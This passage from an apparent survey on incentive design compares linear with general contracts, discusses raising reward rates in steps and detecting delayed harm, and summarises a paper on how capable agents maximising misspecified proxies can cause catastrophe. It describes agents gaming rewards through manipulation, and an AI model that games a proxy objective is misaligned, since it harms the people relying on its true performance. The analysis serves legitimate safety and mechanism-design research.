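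|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

Each harder action creates more value, but the principal has to give up so large a share to get the agent to take it that she always keeps 1. If the result reveals which action he took, she can instead pay him 97.2 for a result of 100 and nothing for any other result, which leaves her with 2.8. In more extreme versions of the example, the amount she keeps approaches 3, and with n actions it approaches n.

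This is consistent with Carroll's theorem, because the two use different measures of a contract. The ratio of n compares earnings when the principal knows every action the agent could take, while Carroll's theorem compares worst-case earnings when there may be actions she doesn't know about. The contract that pays 97.2 for a result of 100 guarantees her almost nothing. If the agent had a costless action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing 100, he would choose it, and she would earn 0.0028 on average. If she instead offered a tiny share of whatever the agent produces, she would be guaranteed almost 1.

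Linear contracts perform poorly only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. If the highest average reward is H times the lowest, the worst ratio grows only with the logarithm of H.

Linear contracts are also easier to improve by trial and error. The survey reports bounds by Zhu, Bates and colleagues on how quickly a principal can learn when she tries a new contract in each round. Halving her average loss takes roughly 8 times as many rounds with linear contracts, but can take at least 4,096 times as many with general contracts and ten possible results.

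### Raising the reward in small steps

A principal who has settled on a linear reward still has to choose β. She can raise it in small steps and re-measure, as described earlier. She can also try each new rate on a randomly chosen group first and extend it to everyone only if welfare rose.

This works well when the agent's mix of activities changes gradually. In the earlier example where work gets harder faster than manipulation, suppose the principal raises β in steps of 0.1 and recalculates the best rate from the current false share each time. She continues at 0.4, where the calculation gives a higher rate, and stops at 0.5, where it gives a lower one. The true best rate is 0.46, and either 0.4 or 0.5 gives a net surplus within 2% of the maximum.

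Measuring the effect of a small step takes a large sample, though. In the button-pressing experiment, raising the piece rate from 4 to 10 cents increased the average score by 43 points, but with about 560 people in each group, the standard error of that difference was 36. A company couldn't be confident from those two groups that the higher rate had any effect. Halving a step roughly halves the effect, so the company needs four times as many people to measure it equally well. The false share is even harder to measure, because somebody has to check which gains are real.

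Changing the reward in small steps gives no warning of a sudden jump, like the one at β = 1 in the example with fake accounts, but testing on a small group limits the damage. If β rises from 0.9 to 1.1 for 5% of agents and they start to manipulate, average gross welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.69. If β rises for everyone, it falls to −3.3.

It also matters whether the jump lies above or below the current rate. Dütting and colleagues point out that a principal who pays slightly too large a share of her true reward loses only a little, but if she pays slightly too small a share, she may lose the agent's effort altogether. In their running example, a share of 50% earns her 3, a share of 51% earns 2.94, and a share of 49% earns only 2.04. This suggests erring upwards, but that is the dangerous choice when a higher reward could make manipulation worth starting.

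Delayed harm is harder to detect than a jump. Suppose a bonus of β raises welfare by β in the same month but lowers it by β² six months later, perhaps because customers slowly lose trust. The lasting effect is β − β², which is largest at β = 0.5. The company starts at zero and raises β by 0.1 each month.

| Month | β | Welfare gain seen that month | Lasting gain at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
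| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.84 | −0.24 |

The company first sees welfare fall in month 12, when the bonus is more than twice its best level. If it judges each step only by comparing two freshly drawn groups over a single month, it never sees the harm, because both groups carry the same damage from earlier bonuses and the group with the higher bonus always looks better by 0.1. To find the best rate, the company has to wait more than six months at each step, and it has to know to wait that long. Keeping one group permanently without a bonus would reveal the harm, but no sooner than in the table.

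### Limiting what the agent can do

A designer can limit the agent instead of adjusting the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the theoretical case for this. The paper calls performance *catastrophic* if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of two agents. One knows nothing about its environment or what the designer wants, so it achieves little and does little damage. The other is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary objective.

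Its main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true objective to avoid catastrophe. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse relative to the threshold. Dividing by p reflects the need for contingency plans, since most of the safe outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable.

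The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, that the proxy scores outcomes and not actions, and that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy fully. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other and of what is attainable. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because people who learn that one outcome is terrible usually learn something about similar ones. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but the groups must still be independent.

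The minimum depends on D and p, which nobody has measured. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million. The minimum is then 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The paper reaches a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes.

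The result on limited capability assumes an agent that maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence of its policy from a harmless starting policy. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ > 0 lead the agent to earn more true reward, on average, than the starting policy. The proof constructs the proxy by scaling down the true reward and adding a large amount of noise, then shows that average true reward still has a positive slope in λ at λ = 0.

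This is the same kind of local approximation used throughout, with λ in place of β. It shows that a small enough λ helps, but not how small λ must be or how much the designer gains. The improvement is also an average over the possible noise, so a designer with an unlucky proxy could lose from the first step. Early stopping and chi-squared penalties also keep an agent close to its starting policy, but they require an estimate of how closely the proxy matches the true reward.

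The paper acknowledges that limiting capability also limits what the agent can achieve. It suggests updating the proxy as the designer watches the agent act, which resembles raising a reward in steps. Its theorems don't cover such updates because they assume a fixed proxy.
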